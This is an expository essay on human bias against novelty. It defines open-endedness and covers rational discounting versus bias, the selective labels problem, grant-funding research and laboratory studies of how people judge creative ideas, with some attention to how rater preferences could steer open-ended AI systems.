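# Human bias against novelty as a limit on judging unprecedented artifacts

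## What it means to misjudge something new

Human bias against novelty is the tendency to rate unfamiliar ideas, designs, research proposals and works of art lower than their prospects warrant. Psychologists have looked for it in laboratory experiments, and economists have looked for it in the records of funding agencies. It now also matters for artificial intelligence, because some researchers want to build systems that keep producing new things indefinitely, and people would steer those systems by rating the outputs. If people give the lowest ratings to the outputs they know least about, they will push the system back towards familiar ones.

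In the Google DeepMind position paper *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain that open-ended systems are hard to steer because they often have no well-defined objective for a designer to adjust and because they are unpredictable by design. They mention letting human choices drive the search as one option. Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking favourites from computer-generated variants, worked this way. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a replication in which vision-language models (AI models that take in both images and text) replaced the visitors. In either version, the picker decides what the system builds on next, so a picker's taste for the familiar would carry over from one generation of pictures to the next.

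### Five terms

An artifact is anything that a person or machine produces and submits for judgement. In *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*, Abraham (2023) gives the everyday example of a recipe for a cocktail with anchovies.

An artifact's novelty is how much it differs from what a given judge already knows, or from what is already on record. Most drinkers would find the anchovy cocktail very novel, but a bartender who has served it every night for a year would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) takes two reference points for novelty from the philosopher Margaret Boden: new to its maker, and new in all of history. Newton's calculus was new to Newton even if Leibniz got there first. The choice of reference point can change a measurement a great deal. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of people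 who run AI agents on the online agent community Moltbook, one user's agent ranked near the top of the population on a within-agent measure of novelty but at the 17.6th percentile on another measure.

Creativity is novelty together with value. *The neuronal basis of human creativity* gives the example of a meaningless line scribbled on a napkin, which is new but which nobody would call creative. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, add an aeroplane made of cinderblocks (original, useless) and a reinvented wheel (useful, unoriginal). They propose to score creativity as a weighted geometric mean of originality $O$ and utility $U$, each between 0 and 1. With equal weights this is $\sqrt{O \times U}$. An artifact with $O = 0.9$ and $U = 0.1$ scores 0.3, where a plain average would give it 0.5, and if utility is zero the whole score is zero. A zero is reasonable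 for the cinderblock aeroplane, but a rater who wrongly sees no use in a strange artifact also gives it no credit for its originality.

Risk is uncertainty about whether a project will succeed, and people often confuse it with novelty. Driving across a desert in a twenty-year-old car is risky, though neither the car nor the road is new. *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* (Franzoni and Stephan, 2021) gives the example of James Allison, who had spent most of his career on antibodies that block CTLA-4, a molecule that damps down the immune response. By the mid-2000s, other immune treatments for cancer had disappointed or caused serious harm, and drug companies had lost interest. Allison carried on with a small biotech firm, though continuing his old line of work was arguably the risky choice. The resulting drug was approved in 2011, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. *Funding risky research*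 (Franzoni, 2023) makes the general point that many risky lines of work are old, and are risky because they have failed so often. Work can also be novel without being risky. Archaeologists who dig at a site they have already identified are sure to find something, although they cannot know what.

Preference feedback consists of human ratings of an AI system's outputs, or choices between them, that developers use to train or steer the system. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is one example. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which outputs people will prefer, and then train the main system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, warn that annotators who favour conventional answers would narrow a model's outputs towards typical ones.

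### When is a system open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues wanted a definition that excludes the many machines whose endless new output is mostly worthless. In their definition, a system $S$ produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3, \ldots$ while an observer $O$ watches. After seeing the first $t$ artifacts, the observer has a statistical model, $\hat{X}_t$, for predicting any later artifact $X_T$. A loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how bad that prediction is.

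The system displays novelty if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

If an observer stops learning at any moment, for every artifact produced after that moment there is a later one that the observer would predict even worse on average.

The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

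Here the artifact stays fixed and the observer keeps watching. The longer the observer has watched, the better the prediction. (Hughes and colleagues admit that this is strict, and suggest a looser version in which the loss may rise now and then, with a small probability.)

A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if it meets both the novelty condition and the learnability condition. Under the novelty condition, artifacts must become harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning. Under the learnability condition, they must become easier to predict for an observer who goes on learning, so the two conditions are compatible. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student reading papers from another laboratory. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper makes the next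 one easier to understand.

A television can keep showing pictures nobody has seen before and still not be open-ended, because open-endedness requires both novelty and learnability. If the television shows uniform random static, an observer can learn the statistics of static, but after that every frame is equally unpredictable, so novelty runs out. Now suppose someone keeps switching it to new channels with arbitrary statistics. Each switch may bring a surprise, but learnability fails because the old channels carry no information about the next one, so watching longer doesn't help.

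Whether something is novel, and whether it can be learned from, depends on the observer. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself, produced a long series of increasingly strong strategies. An oracle who already knew perfect play, and who scored each strategy by its win rate against that play, would find none of them novel. A human expert finds the same strategies surprising and can learn from them. An average player is surprised sooner and at some point stops learning, because the moves have become too strange to imitate. The observer also sets the loss function, which determines what is worth predicting. A student reading papers, for example, attends to the method and ignores the font.

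The same system can be open-ended for some human raters and little better than static for others. Averaging their ratings mixes the two groups together.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt the same definition and apply it to AI safety. They warn that artifacts an observer has judged safe may not be representative of later, more novel ones, so a check at one stage does not certify the next. The definition also implies that an open-ended system will keep presenting raters with things that their existing knowledge predicts badly. It does not imply that they will rate those things low, because the loss measures failed prediction, and someone who failed to predict an artifact may overrate it as easily as underrate it. Experiments and records are needed to establish whether people mark down the unfamiliar.

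### Error, bias and fair discount

A judge's score can differ from an artifact's true value because of random error. *Subjective semantic surprise resulting from divided attention* argues that surprise is partly subjective, so what a rater is experiencing when an idea arrives can change how they rate it. If such errors are unrelated to novelty, they average out over enough raters.

But scatter can do harm. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that funding agencies typically decide by a simple average of reviewers' scores, and that more novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high scores. When scores have a maximum, an average close to it requires near-unanimity. A proposal that splits its reviewers can lose for that reason alone, even if none of them is biased against new ideas.

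A novelty penalty is a lower score for a more novel artifact when other features are equal. The term leaves open whether the lower score is a mistake. Part of it may be a rational discount, the reduction that a well-calibrated judge would make because the evidence is weak or the expected success low. Whatever exceeds that is novelty bias. As a rough sketch, which assumes that the parts simply add up,

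$$\text{score} = v - d(n) - b(n) + e,$$

where $v$ is the artifact's value, $n$ its novelty, $d$ the rational discount, $b$ the bias and $e$ random error. Extra judges shrink $e$. They do nothing to $d$ or $b$ if they all share the same outlook. And a comparison of novel with familiar artifacts of equal value yields the sum $d + b$, never $b$ alone.

In a hypothetical example, an investor looks at 100 familiar designs, of which 30 would work, and 100 unfamiliar ones, of which 10 would, but cannot tell the good from the bad within either group. A calibrated investor gives each familiar design a 30% chance and each unfamiliar one 10%, and backs only familiar designs. Ten workable inventions go unfunded, while 70 designs that would fail rank above them. Their inventors have good reason to feel wronged, but the investor has made no mistake. A second investor, biased against novelty, gives each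 unfamiliar design a 4% chance, which is six percentage points too low. Both investors make the same decisions, so someone who saw only those decisions could not tell which one was biased.

The right discount also depends on what the judge is after. De Freitas and colleagues describe the generation of ideas as a search for outliers, in which one exceptional idea is worth more than dozens of average ones. A funder hunting for such an idea should tolerate long odds that would be foolish for a funder who needs dependable results. Some people want novelty for its own sake. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, users whose agents scored high on novelty valued it as an end in itself, and one wanted to find out if an agent could keep producing even slight novelty without outside help. For that user, marking an output down because it was odd would be an error by the user's own standard. (People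 who run AI agents and hope for surprises are hardly typical raters, of course.)

A finding that judges penalise novelty, or weigh risk heavily, does not establish whether they are wrong to do so. In the mock grant reviews behind *Peer review*, the risks of a proposal predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did. The reviewers may have been too timid, or the risks may have been real and the strengths mostly promises. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) links low ratings for novel proposals to a fixation on feasibility, and possibly to reviewers misunderstanding work outside their own field. A reviewer who fixates on feasibility may well be right if proposals that look infeasible usually fail. One can use a formal model of discounting to calculate how large the discount should be under given assumptions, but checking those assumptions requires knowing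 how the rejected proposals would have turned out.

### The missing outcomes

When people reject something new, usually nobody knows whether they misjudged it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from lending. D'Amour once advised a company that wanted to improve its loan decisions with machine learning. The company had repayment records only for loans that its human loan officers had approved. If the algorithm would have refused one of those loans, the company could check whether the borrower had defaulted, but if it would have approved an applicant the officers had turned down, there was no repayment record to check.

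Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits its formal statement in machine learning to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. It also notes an older, related problem in medicine called verification bias, in which estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when doctors establish the true diagnosis only in patients they selected for a definitive test.

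How much does the gap matter? D'Amour, commenting on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, gives a formula for the simplest case. Let $D$ be the human decision and $A$ the decision of the rival system, with 0 for accept and 1 for refuse. Let a wrong acceptance cost 1 and a wrong refusal cost $\ell_{01}$. Without further assumptions, the data confine the difference in quality between the two only to a range of width

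$$(1 + \ell_{01}) \cdot \Pr(D = 1,\ A = 0).$$

The probability is the share of applicants whom the loan officers refused and the rival would have accepted. Suppose it is 20%, and that lending to someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid each count as a loss of 1. If all the applicants in that 20% would have defaulted, the rival is worse by 0.2 per applicant. If they would all have repaid, the officers are worse by 0.2. The width of the range is therefore 0.4.

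The same reasoning applies if a review panel replaces the loan officers and a reviewer friendlier to novelty replaces the algorithm. The disputed cases are the unfamiliar proposals that the panel refused. More data on the funded projects won't narrow the range, but outcomes for some of the refused proposals would. A second panel with different habits can also narrow it, because it accepts some of the proposals that the first turned down.

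A panel learns of its mistake when a strange idea it backed fails, but not when it rejects a good one, unless someone else takes that idea up. De Freitas and colleagues call the failures of screening invisible by construction. They add that an AI trained on a panel's past pass-or-fail decisions inherits the panel's biases. They would instead train it on later outcomes where these exist, but an idea that was never built typically has none.

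Loans are an easy case in one respect, because everyone agrees on what a default is. Franzoni and Stephan observe that the value of research results is hard to measure, especially in the short term, and can remain subjective even in the long term. Many failed attempts also go unpublished, so past experience is a poor guide to the odds of success. In the arts, standards change over time. Abraham quotes the psychologist Robert Weisberg, who argues that judgements of value fluctuate so much over history that judgements of creativity based on them must be unreliable. Even a complete record of what happened to every rejected artifact would leave some of these questions open.

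Researchers who study novelty bias use an observable substitute for true value, and the substitute varies with the kind of study. For scientific papers and funded projects, they usually use later citations, which accumulate slowly and come from scientists who may share the reviewers' tastes. For products and shows, they use sales or adoption, which can be measured only for those that were launched. In mathematics and Go, a checked proof or a won game is much firmer evidence, though a proof shows only that a theorem is true, not whether it was worth proving. Where none of these measures exists, as with most ideas produced in laboratory studies, researchers use ratings from another panel, whose members may dislike the unfamiliar just as much.

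## Why an evaluator might mark down the unfamiliar

People may mark down an unfamiliar artifact before judging its merits, because they prefer what they have met before. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated exposure to something is enough to improve a person's attitude towards it. The paper begins with a news story about a student who attended a speech class at Oregon State University inside a big black bag, with only bare feet showing. According to the professor, the other students were hostile at first, then curious, and finally friendly.

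Zajonc gave 100 college students 154 pairs of opposites and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. In all but 28 pairs, the word most students chose was also the more common one in print. People may just write more often about things they like, so Zajonc also varied how often people saw nonsense words and symbols, and the ones they saw more often came to seem more favourable. In *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning* (1974), Zajonc, Markus and Wilson tested stimuli that people initially liked or disliked. Ratings of both rose with exposure, unless something unpleasant accompanied every showing.

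If mere exposure alone determined ratings, a judge would rate an artifact lowest at first sight and higher after seeing it again. Extreme strangeness would make no difference, because any artifact new to the judge has had zero exposures, however odd it is.

Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman argued in 2004 that people like what they can process easily, and that they mistake the ease for a quality of the thing itself. Repetition makes processing easier, but so do symmetry, strong contrast and resemblance to a typical example. This theory of processing fluency predicts that extreme novelty will fare worst, since the judge has little in memory to help, and that clear presentation will recover some of the loss. Fluency is probably not the whole explanation of mere exposure, though. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* reports six experiments in which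 people's liking for repeated letters, non-words and abstract images grew more when they also rehearsed them mentally, a result that fluency plus mistaken attribution does not explain.

George Mandler's 1982 theory of schema congruity explains a judge's reaction to something new by how far it departs from the judge's expectations. A schema is a mental outline of what a kind of thing is like, such as what belongs in a cocktail. Mandler thought that people enjoy a small departure from the outline because they can make sense of it. A departure so large that they have to rebuild the outline can produce delight or strong dislike, and if they can't make sense of it at all, the feeling is negative. Extreme novelty should therefore split judges according to whether they can make sense of it, and more time or background knowledge should help them do so.

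In the early 1970s, Daniel Berlyne described the relation between novelty and pleasure as an inverted U. Very familiar things bore people and very strange ones are unpleasant, so moderate novelty pleases most. On this view, a judge can understand an extremely novel artifact and still dislike it. But repetition makes a thing less novel, so people should like a strange artifact more over the first few showings and less over later ones. Pooled results from exposure experiments show that rise and fall for visual stimuli, but not for sounds. Berlyne's curve also gives one reason why studies of novelty disagree, because researchers who sample only mildly novel artifacts will find that people reward novelty.

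### From liking to scoring

All four theories explain liking, but a grant reviewer has to forecast what a project will achieve, and could in principle dislike a proposal and still score it highly. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) compares three accounts of how reviewers arrive at their scores. It separates a proposal's novelty, measured against all published research, from its intellectual distance, which is how little a particular reviewer's expertise overlaps with the proposal.

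In the first account, each reviewer receives a noisy signal of a proposal's true quality. Less knowledgeable reviewers make bigger errors, but the errors are as likely to be too high as too low. Reviewers may also take off points for uncertainty itself. Novelty can add what economists call ambiguity, where nobody can put a probability on the outcome, and people tend to avoid bets of that kind. (Franzoni and Stephan likewise separate high-risk research from research that is subject to ambiguity, and want funders to handle the two differently.)

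The second account is bounded rationality, the idea that reviewers have limited knowledge and rely on rules of thumb. The experts closest to a proposal notice more than outsiders do, and if its promise is obvious but its flaws are subtle, the extra things they notice will mostly be flaws. When a proposal goes beyond existing knowledge, experts interpret it with mental models built for older problems and may misread it. Boudreau and colleagues cite research in which experts working outside their usual domain did worse than simple statistical formulas.

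The third explanation is private interest. A reviewer may favour work close to their own because attention to the field brings it money and prestige. Or the reviewer may try to block a rival's work, or protect an orthodox theory from a competing theory in the same area.

| Account | Reviewer far from the topic | Highly novel proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy signals | Same average score and wider spread; a lower average if reviewers deduct for uncertainty | Same average and wider spread; a lower average if reviewers avoid ambiguity |
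| Bounded rationality | Higher average, because outsiders miss flaws | Lower average, because reviewers misread it |
| Private interests | Lower average if reviewers favour their own field, higher if they sink rivals | Moves the same way as distance, or falls most when the proposal is also close to the reviewer's own work |

Boudreau and colleagues found the pattern in the second row in the grant scores they studied, and the spread of scores did not change with novelty. They concluded that bounded rationality fitted best, but they could not rule out that highly novel proposals really do have worse prospects. They thought this less likely because novel proposals should then also vary more in quality, which would have widened the spread of scores. That argument holds only if reviewers report their unadjusted impressions, and a careful reviewer would adjust them before scoring.

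### Weak evidence pulls scores towards the average

Suppose that the true quality of proposals in some field follows a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. A reviewer's impression $x$ equals the true quality plus random error with standard deviation $s$. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate lies between the impression and the mean:

$$\text{estimate} = 50 + w\,(x - 50), \qquad w = \frac{10^2}{10^2 + s^2}.$$

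Two proposals both look like an 80 to a reviewer. One is on a familiar subject, where the reviewer's error is 5, so $w = 0.8$ and the best estimate is 74. The other is on an unfamiliar subject, where the error is 15, so $w$ is about 0.31 and the best estimate is about 59. The gap of about 15 points is purely a rational discount, since both proposals made the same impression and the reviewer did nothing wrong.

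If two proposals both look like a 20, the familiar one gets 26 and the unfamiliar one gets about 41, so here the unfamiliar proposal comes out ahead. Weak evidence pulls scores towards the middle rather than lowering them all, and over a large pool the estimates for both groups still average 50.

That gives a test for bias. If reviewers give unfamiliar proposals lower scores on average, and not only at the top, weak evidence alone cannot be the reason. Either the unfamiliar proposals are worse as a group, or the reviewers are marking them down out of bias or a dislike of uncertainty. The test needs scores for the whole pool, because a record of awards can be misleading. If a funder supports every proposal with an estimate above 65, it funds about 4.7% of the familiar proposals and only about 0.3% of the unfamiliar ones, although the two groups are equally good. If the cutoff is 40, it funds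 96% of the unfamiliar proposals and 87% of the familiar ones. Most funders are selective, so their awards would show a heavy novelty penalty even if every reviewer were perfectly calibrated.

The spread of scores is harder to interpret. If reviewers report raw impressions, the standard deviation of scores in this example rises from about 11 for familiar proposals to 18 for unfamiliar ones. If they report best estimates, it falls from 8.9 to 5.5. Boudreau and colleagues found neither a rise nor a fall. But if the unfamiliar proposals vary more in true quality, with a standard deviation of 13.4 instead of 10, reviewers who report best estimates would produce a spread of 8.9 in both groups. An unchanged spread is therefore compatible with novel proposals that vary more in quality and are also harder to assess.

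When an artifact is so strange that the reviewer can read almost nothing from it, the estimate depends almost entirely on how good the reviewer believes such artifacts usually are. As the error grows, $w$ approaches zero and the estimate approaches the average for the group, whatever the artifact looks like. A calibrated reviewer who thinks very novel proposals are as good as any others gives it about 50, and one who thinks they average 45 gives it about 45.

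### The case for a discount

Evaluators have decent grounds for a low estimate. Boudreau and colleagues cite a finding that executives have to manage more than 3,000 ideas, on average, for each commercial success. Even a very good screener, who wrongly passed only 5% of the bad ideas, would let through about 150 of them for every success. The odds are better in scientific research, but the rewards for novelty may be modest there too. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, in the 2021 paper version of *Funding Risky Research*, describe a study of chemical relationships in published papers. Papers on previously unexplored relationships received 52% more citations on average than papers that repeated known ones. The extra citations may not have made up for the greater chance of failure.

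Evaluators also have limited time. A panel member for the European Research Council's Starting Grants looked at an average of 137 proposals per call between 2008 and 2013. An hour spent decoding a strange proposal leaves less time for the rest, and a reviewer who expects little from strange proposals will reasonably spend that hour on others.

Public funders also have to justify their spending to taxpayers. If a programme backs a string of failures, politicians may cut it, leaving no money for later novel proposals. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), who criticise cautious funding, concede in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* that many risky or novel proposals have no significant potential for a breakthrough. They leave open whether a process friendlier to novelty would fund more of the proposals that do have that potential.

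The career of Katalin Karikó shows how hard it is to tell a fair discount from a mistake. Karikó wanted to use synthetic messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, to treat disease. While on the faculty of the University of Pennsylvania she submitted more than 20 grant applications and won nothing, and the university took her off her faculty position. Her approach later became the basis of two Covid-19 vaccines. But in the early 1990s nobody knew how to stop the body from attacking the injected RNA. Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman published their solution only in 2005. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers accept that the early rejections could reflect this unsolved problem, or panels that were too averse to risk. (Reviewers did not even agree on whether the work was new. Of the three who read a 2007 application of hers, two called it novel and the third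 complained of a "relative lack of novelty".)

One reply to the defenders of discounting is that the evidence is weak partly because funders won't pay for it. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, point out that slow progress in a neglected area may be both a cause and a result of its lack of funding. Panels that insist on preliminary results make this worse, since applicants must remove much of the risk before they receive the grant. The reviewer's error was fixed in the Bayesian example, but a funder can reduce it. If a cheap pilot study cuts the error from 15 to 5 and the proposal still looks like an 80, its estimate rises from 59 to 74. According to Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, the California Institute of Technology once ran a programme of this kind. Faculty sent in a short proposal, heard back within days, and could receive $25,000 to $250,000 a year for two years,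 enough to gather data for a full application elsewhere.

Another complaint is that a single score for impact hides the reviewer's discount. Franzoni and Veugelers observe that such a score combines how valuable a result would be with how likely it is. Suppose one project has a 5% chance of a result worth 100, and another will certainly produce a result worth 5. A reviewer who multiplies value by probability gives both the same score. The funder then cannot tell which project might have produced a breakthrough, and cannot undo the discount for low probability even if it wants to fund long shots.

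### When failures are cheap to drop

The strongest of the replies, in my example's terms, is that the average is often the wrong number to look at. Suppose a novel project's value follows a bell curve with mean 4 and standard deviation 10, and a conventional project is worth almost exactly 5. A funder who must live with the result, good or bad, should choose the conventional one. Now suppose that the funder can find out how the novel project is going and abandon it at no cost if its value turns out to be negative. Every loss becomes a zero, and the expected value becomes

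$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) = 4 \times 0.655 + 10 \times 0.368 \approx 6.3,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, $\Phi$ the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below the given value, and $\varphi$ the height of the curve there. The novel project is now the better choice. The right to abandon adds 2.3 to its value and next to nothing to the conventional project's, which was never going to fail.

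A reviewer who scored the novel project at 4 accurately forecast its mean, but a funder who ranked projects by that forecast would choose the wrong one.

The "at no cost" assumption matters a lot. If learning whether the novel project works costs 2 units of money, its value falls to 4.3 and the conventional project is again the better choice. A Picbreeder visitor who dislikes where a picture is heading can go back and breed from another one, so trying a strange picture takes only a few clicks. Building a particle detector to try an idea is far more expensive. Azoulay and Li recommend staged funding, in which a funder starts small and commits more once an idea has shown promise, as venture capitalists do. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers like the idea but think it suits only research that can start without large fixed costs and make substantial progress quickly, which they say is the exception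 in the natural sciences. Azoulay and Li also warn that under staged funding, scientists who fear losing the next instalment may choose safer work from the start.

The calculation changes again when a funder backs many projects. If ten independent novel projects each have the bell curve above, and only the best result matters, its expected value is about 19. The best of ten conventional projects is still worth 5. Azoulay and Li give a more dramatic example, in which 200,000 projects cost $1 million each and any one of them might lead to a cure for cancer. They put the chance that at least one succeeds at 87%, which is roughly right if each project has a 1 in 100,000 chance. But they print 1 in 10 million, which would give the whole $200 billion programme a chance of about 2%. The error doesn't undermine the principle, but it shows how much the argument depends on probabilities that nobody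 can estimate well for unprecedented work.

It also depends on the projects failing independently. If all 200,000 rest on one mistaken assumption, they will fail together. Conventional projects are especially vulnerable because they tend to share assumptions. For many years the US National Institutes of Health concentrated its Alzheimer's funding on the hypothesis that a protein fragment called beta-amyloid causes the disease, and drugs based on that hypothesis repeatedly failed. Azoulay and Li cite this case to argue for funding a more varied set of hypotheses. A novel project that looked slightly worse than each amyloid project could still have been the better addition to the set, because it might have succeeded where they all failed.

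Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers see two practical difficulties with portfolios. Panels can rarely tell how correlated the prospects of different research projects are. A panel that balances its portfolio will also sometimes reject a proposal that scored higher than one it funds, and the rejected applicant may fairly resent this.

The argument from taxpayers looks weaker in this light. Taxpayers own the whole portfolio and gain if one success pays for many failures, but a visible flop hurts the panel and the agency. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers describe panels that behave like insurance agents and dwell on what could go wrong, especially as grants get larger. That caution may be rational for the agency, whose budget is at stake, and still cost the public money. Azoulay and Li recall a study of a bacterium from the hot springs of Yellowstone, which a politician could have cited as an example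 of waste. An enzyme from the bacterium later made possible the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method of copying DNA.

A funder's method of choosing should depend on how much a mistake would cost. Azoulay and Li report that venture capital firms often back an early-stage company if a single partner will champion it, but tend to require a majority or a consensus for mature companies, where more money is at risk. They suggest that science funders could likewise rank proposals by their highest score in programmes meant for transformative research, and continue to use the average score for renewals of existing grants.

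For a long time, people relied mostly on anecdotes to judge whether real panels discount unfamiliar work too much. Azoulay (2023), in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, found surprisingly little evidence for the common belief that peer review punishes risk-taking, and noted that most research on the subject had measured novelty rather than risk.

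## Laboratory experiments on how people judge new ideas

In a laboratory, a researcher can show two groups of people the same idea, unsettle one group, and see whether that group rates the idea lower. Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010) did this in two experiments in *The Bias Against Creativity*, published in *Psychological Science* in 2012. They wanted to explain why companies, scientific institutions and teachers ask for creativity but then reject it. They suspected that people have a bias against creativity that they don't openly acknowledge and that emerges when they want to reduce uncertainty.

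The first experiment had 73 participants. The researchers told 28 of them that they might receive extra money through a random lottery, and offered the other 45 no such chance. In a pilot with 82 people, the lottery had made people feel more uncertain. (It also gave them some money to hope for, so uncertainty was not the only difference between the groups.)

Everyone then took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to estimate how closely a person connects two things. The person sorts words on a screen as fast as possible using two keys. In one round, words about creativity, such as "novel" and "inventive", share a key with unpleasant words, such as "vomit" and "agony", while words about practicality share the other key with pleasant words, such as "cake" and "sunshine". Another round reverses the pairing. Someone who sorts faster when creativity is paired with unpleasant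 words presumably has worse associations with creativity than with practicality. The score is the difference in average reaction time between the rounds, divided by the standard deviation of that person's reaction times. In this study, a positive score meant a bias against creativity.

The group without a lottery averaged −0.23, so it leaned towards creativity, while the lottery group averaged +0.15, so it leaned away. For a person whose reaction times have a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds, a score of −0.23 would mean sorting about 70 milliseconds faster when creativity was paired with pleasant words, and a score of +0.15 would mean sorting about 45 milliseconds slower. The groups differed by about three quarters of the standard deviation among participants, which is a large effect for psychology.

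The second experiment used 140 undergraduates and a different way of inducing uncertainty. Half wrote an essay arguing that every problem has only one correct solution, and the other half argued that every problem has more than one. Mueller and colleagues expected the one-solution essay to make people less tolerant of uncertainty. The one-solution group again scored higher on implicit bias (0.07 against −0.16, about half a standard deviation). Both groups then rated the creativity of a running shoe that used nanotechnology to adjust the thickness of its fabric to cool the foot and reduce blisters. On a scale from 1 to 7, the one-solution group gave it 5.06 and the other group 5.76, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

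### Why the two kinds of attitude came apart

The participants also openly rated words about creativity and practicality, from strongly negative to strongly positive. In the first experiment creativity averaged 5.37 out of 7 and practicality 5.43, and neither the lottery nor the essay detectably changed the gap between them. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to a strong social norm in favour of creativity and to people's real liking for it. People may be reluctant to admit that they don't want something everyone praises, and a reaction-time test is harder to fake.

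The two measures might also differ without anybody hiding anything. In an open rating, people are asked for their settled opinion of a word like "inventive", and a lottery gives them no reason to change it. A speeded sorting task may instead pick up whatever is on their minds at the time.

Psychologists have long argued about what implicit association tests measure. One person's score can change considerably between sittings, scores predict behaviour only weakly, and a fast response may come from knowing a common association without believing it. The score in this study also compares creativity with practicality, so it would rise if uncertain people valued practicality more without thinking any less of creativity, which would be a reasonable reaction to uncertainty.

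The shoe ratings are better evidence because they are judgements of an actual idea. But implicit bias explains little of the difference between the groups. The one-solution essay lowered the rating by 0.64 points in the statistical model, and by 0.56 points after adding implicit bias, which therefore leaves about seven eighths of the effect unexplained. Feelings of uncertainty don't explain it either. The one-solution group reported feeling more uncertain when evaluating an idea, but across participants this feeling had almost no correlation with the shoe's rating (−0.01).

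In the Association for Psychological Science's *Is There A Hidden Bias Against Creativity?*, Mueller attributes the uncertainty to people's worries that they won't come up with a good idea, or that it will make them look stupid. These worries don't apply to someone rating a stranger's shoe design.

The biggest gap in the second experiment is that participants rated only one idea, a novel running shoe. People who have just argued that every problem has a single right answer may rate everything more strictly, and might have given an ordinary running shoe a lower score too. The experiment therefore shows that writing a short essay can change how creative an idea seems, but not that it lowers ratings of novel ideas more than familiar ones. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *people are biased against creativity* objected that the shoe was probably beyond current nanotechnology, so people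 might reasonably doubt it. This objection is less convincing because 36 students who rated the shoe beforehand found it very practical.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either experiment. The closest follow-up is a set of three studies that Mueller, Wakslak and Krishnan published in 2014 as *Construing creativity*. They varied construal level, which is how abstractly a person is thinking. Thinking about why one would do something is more abstract than thinking about how one would do it. The researchers used a mindset exercise and spatial distance, since people tend to think more abstractly about things that are far away. People who were thinking concretely rated the same creative idea as less creative than people who were thinking abstractly did. Ratings of uncreative ideas did not change, so concrete thinking did not just make people stricter about everything. Uncertainty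 explained the effect only some of the time. If the finding holds up, a review form that begins with questions about implementation could make a proposal look less creative before the reviewer has considered what it is for. *The Role of Abstraction* (2025) reports that changing construal level can also improve how adolescents select creative ideas.

### Choosing what to back

A person can see that an idea is original and still choose another one. Blair and Mumford (2007), in *Errors in Idea Evaluation*, studied such choices with students at the University of Oklahoma. 210 students invented projects for a fictional charitable foundation, and four doctoral students then rated each project on 12 attributes, including originality, risk and ease of understanding. Another 165 students, playing foundation staff, picked the better project in each of 72 pairs. In each pair, one project scored high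 on some attribute, and the other scored low on it but high on a different one. All the paired projects were above average in usefulness.

For each attribute, Blair and Mumford counted how often students picked a project that had it. The average across attributes was 48%.

| Attribute of the project | How often students picked it |
|---|---|
| Consistent with social norms | 57% |
| Brings the desired outcomes quickly | 55% |
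| Complex to implement | 54% |
| Easy to understand | 53% |
| Risky | 41% |
| Original | 40% |
| Completely described | 33% |

The students had read that the foundation's main goal was to expand in new and useful directions, so they were neglecting part of their instructions. They did so again when they drew up a final list of projects to fund, which included original projects about a fifth less often than average.

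Blair and Mumford overstate their result when they write of an "undeniable disdain" for risky and original ideas. Students still picked original projects in two out of five cases when the alternatives had been selected for other strengths. The attribute students liked least was a complete description, which should appeal to people who dislike uncertainty, so a general fear of the unknown cannot explain both of the bottom two rows of the table. Blair and Mumford suggest that fully described projects looked too obvious or simple to deserve money.

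The experiment also gave some students 20 minutes and others as long as they liked, and allowed some to recommend only five projects. According to Blair and Mumford's abstract, original and risky ideas did better under time pressure when the criteria were loose. In the results, however, risky projects under time pressure did slightly better than average with strict criteria (4.4% against 4.1%) and worse than average with loose ones. The 0.3 percentage point difference is far smaller than the statistical error, so the study gives no good reason to think that rushing people makes them more willing to recommend risky projects.

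Rietzschel (2005), in *From Quantity to Quality*, tested whether people can pick their own best ideas. In one experiment, 55 psychology students spent 15 minutes listing ways to improve teaching in their department and then selected the best idea on their list. Some first marked the ideas worth considering, others first crossed out the bad ones, and a third group chose straight away. Half of the students also read that a good idea is both original and feasible. Crossing out left people with more ideas to consider (10 on average, against about 6), but neither the procedure nor the criteria improved their choices. On average, the chosen idea was no more original or feasible than the rest of the student's list, yet the students were fairly confident that they had chosen well. The experiment had only about nine people in each of its six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

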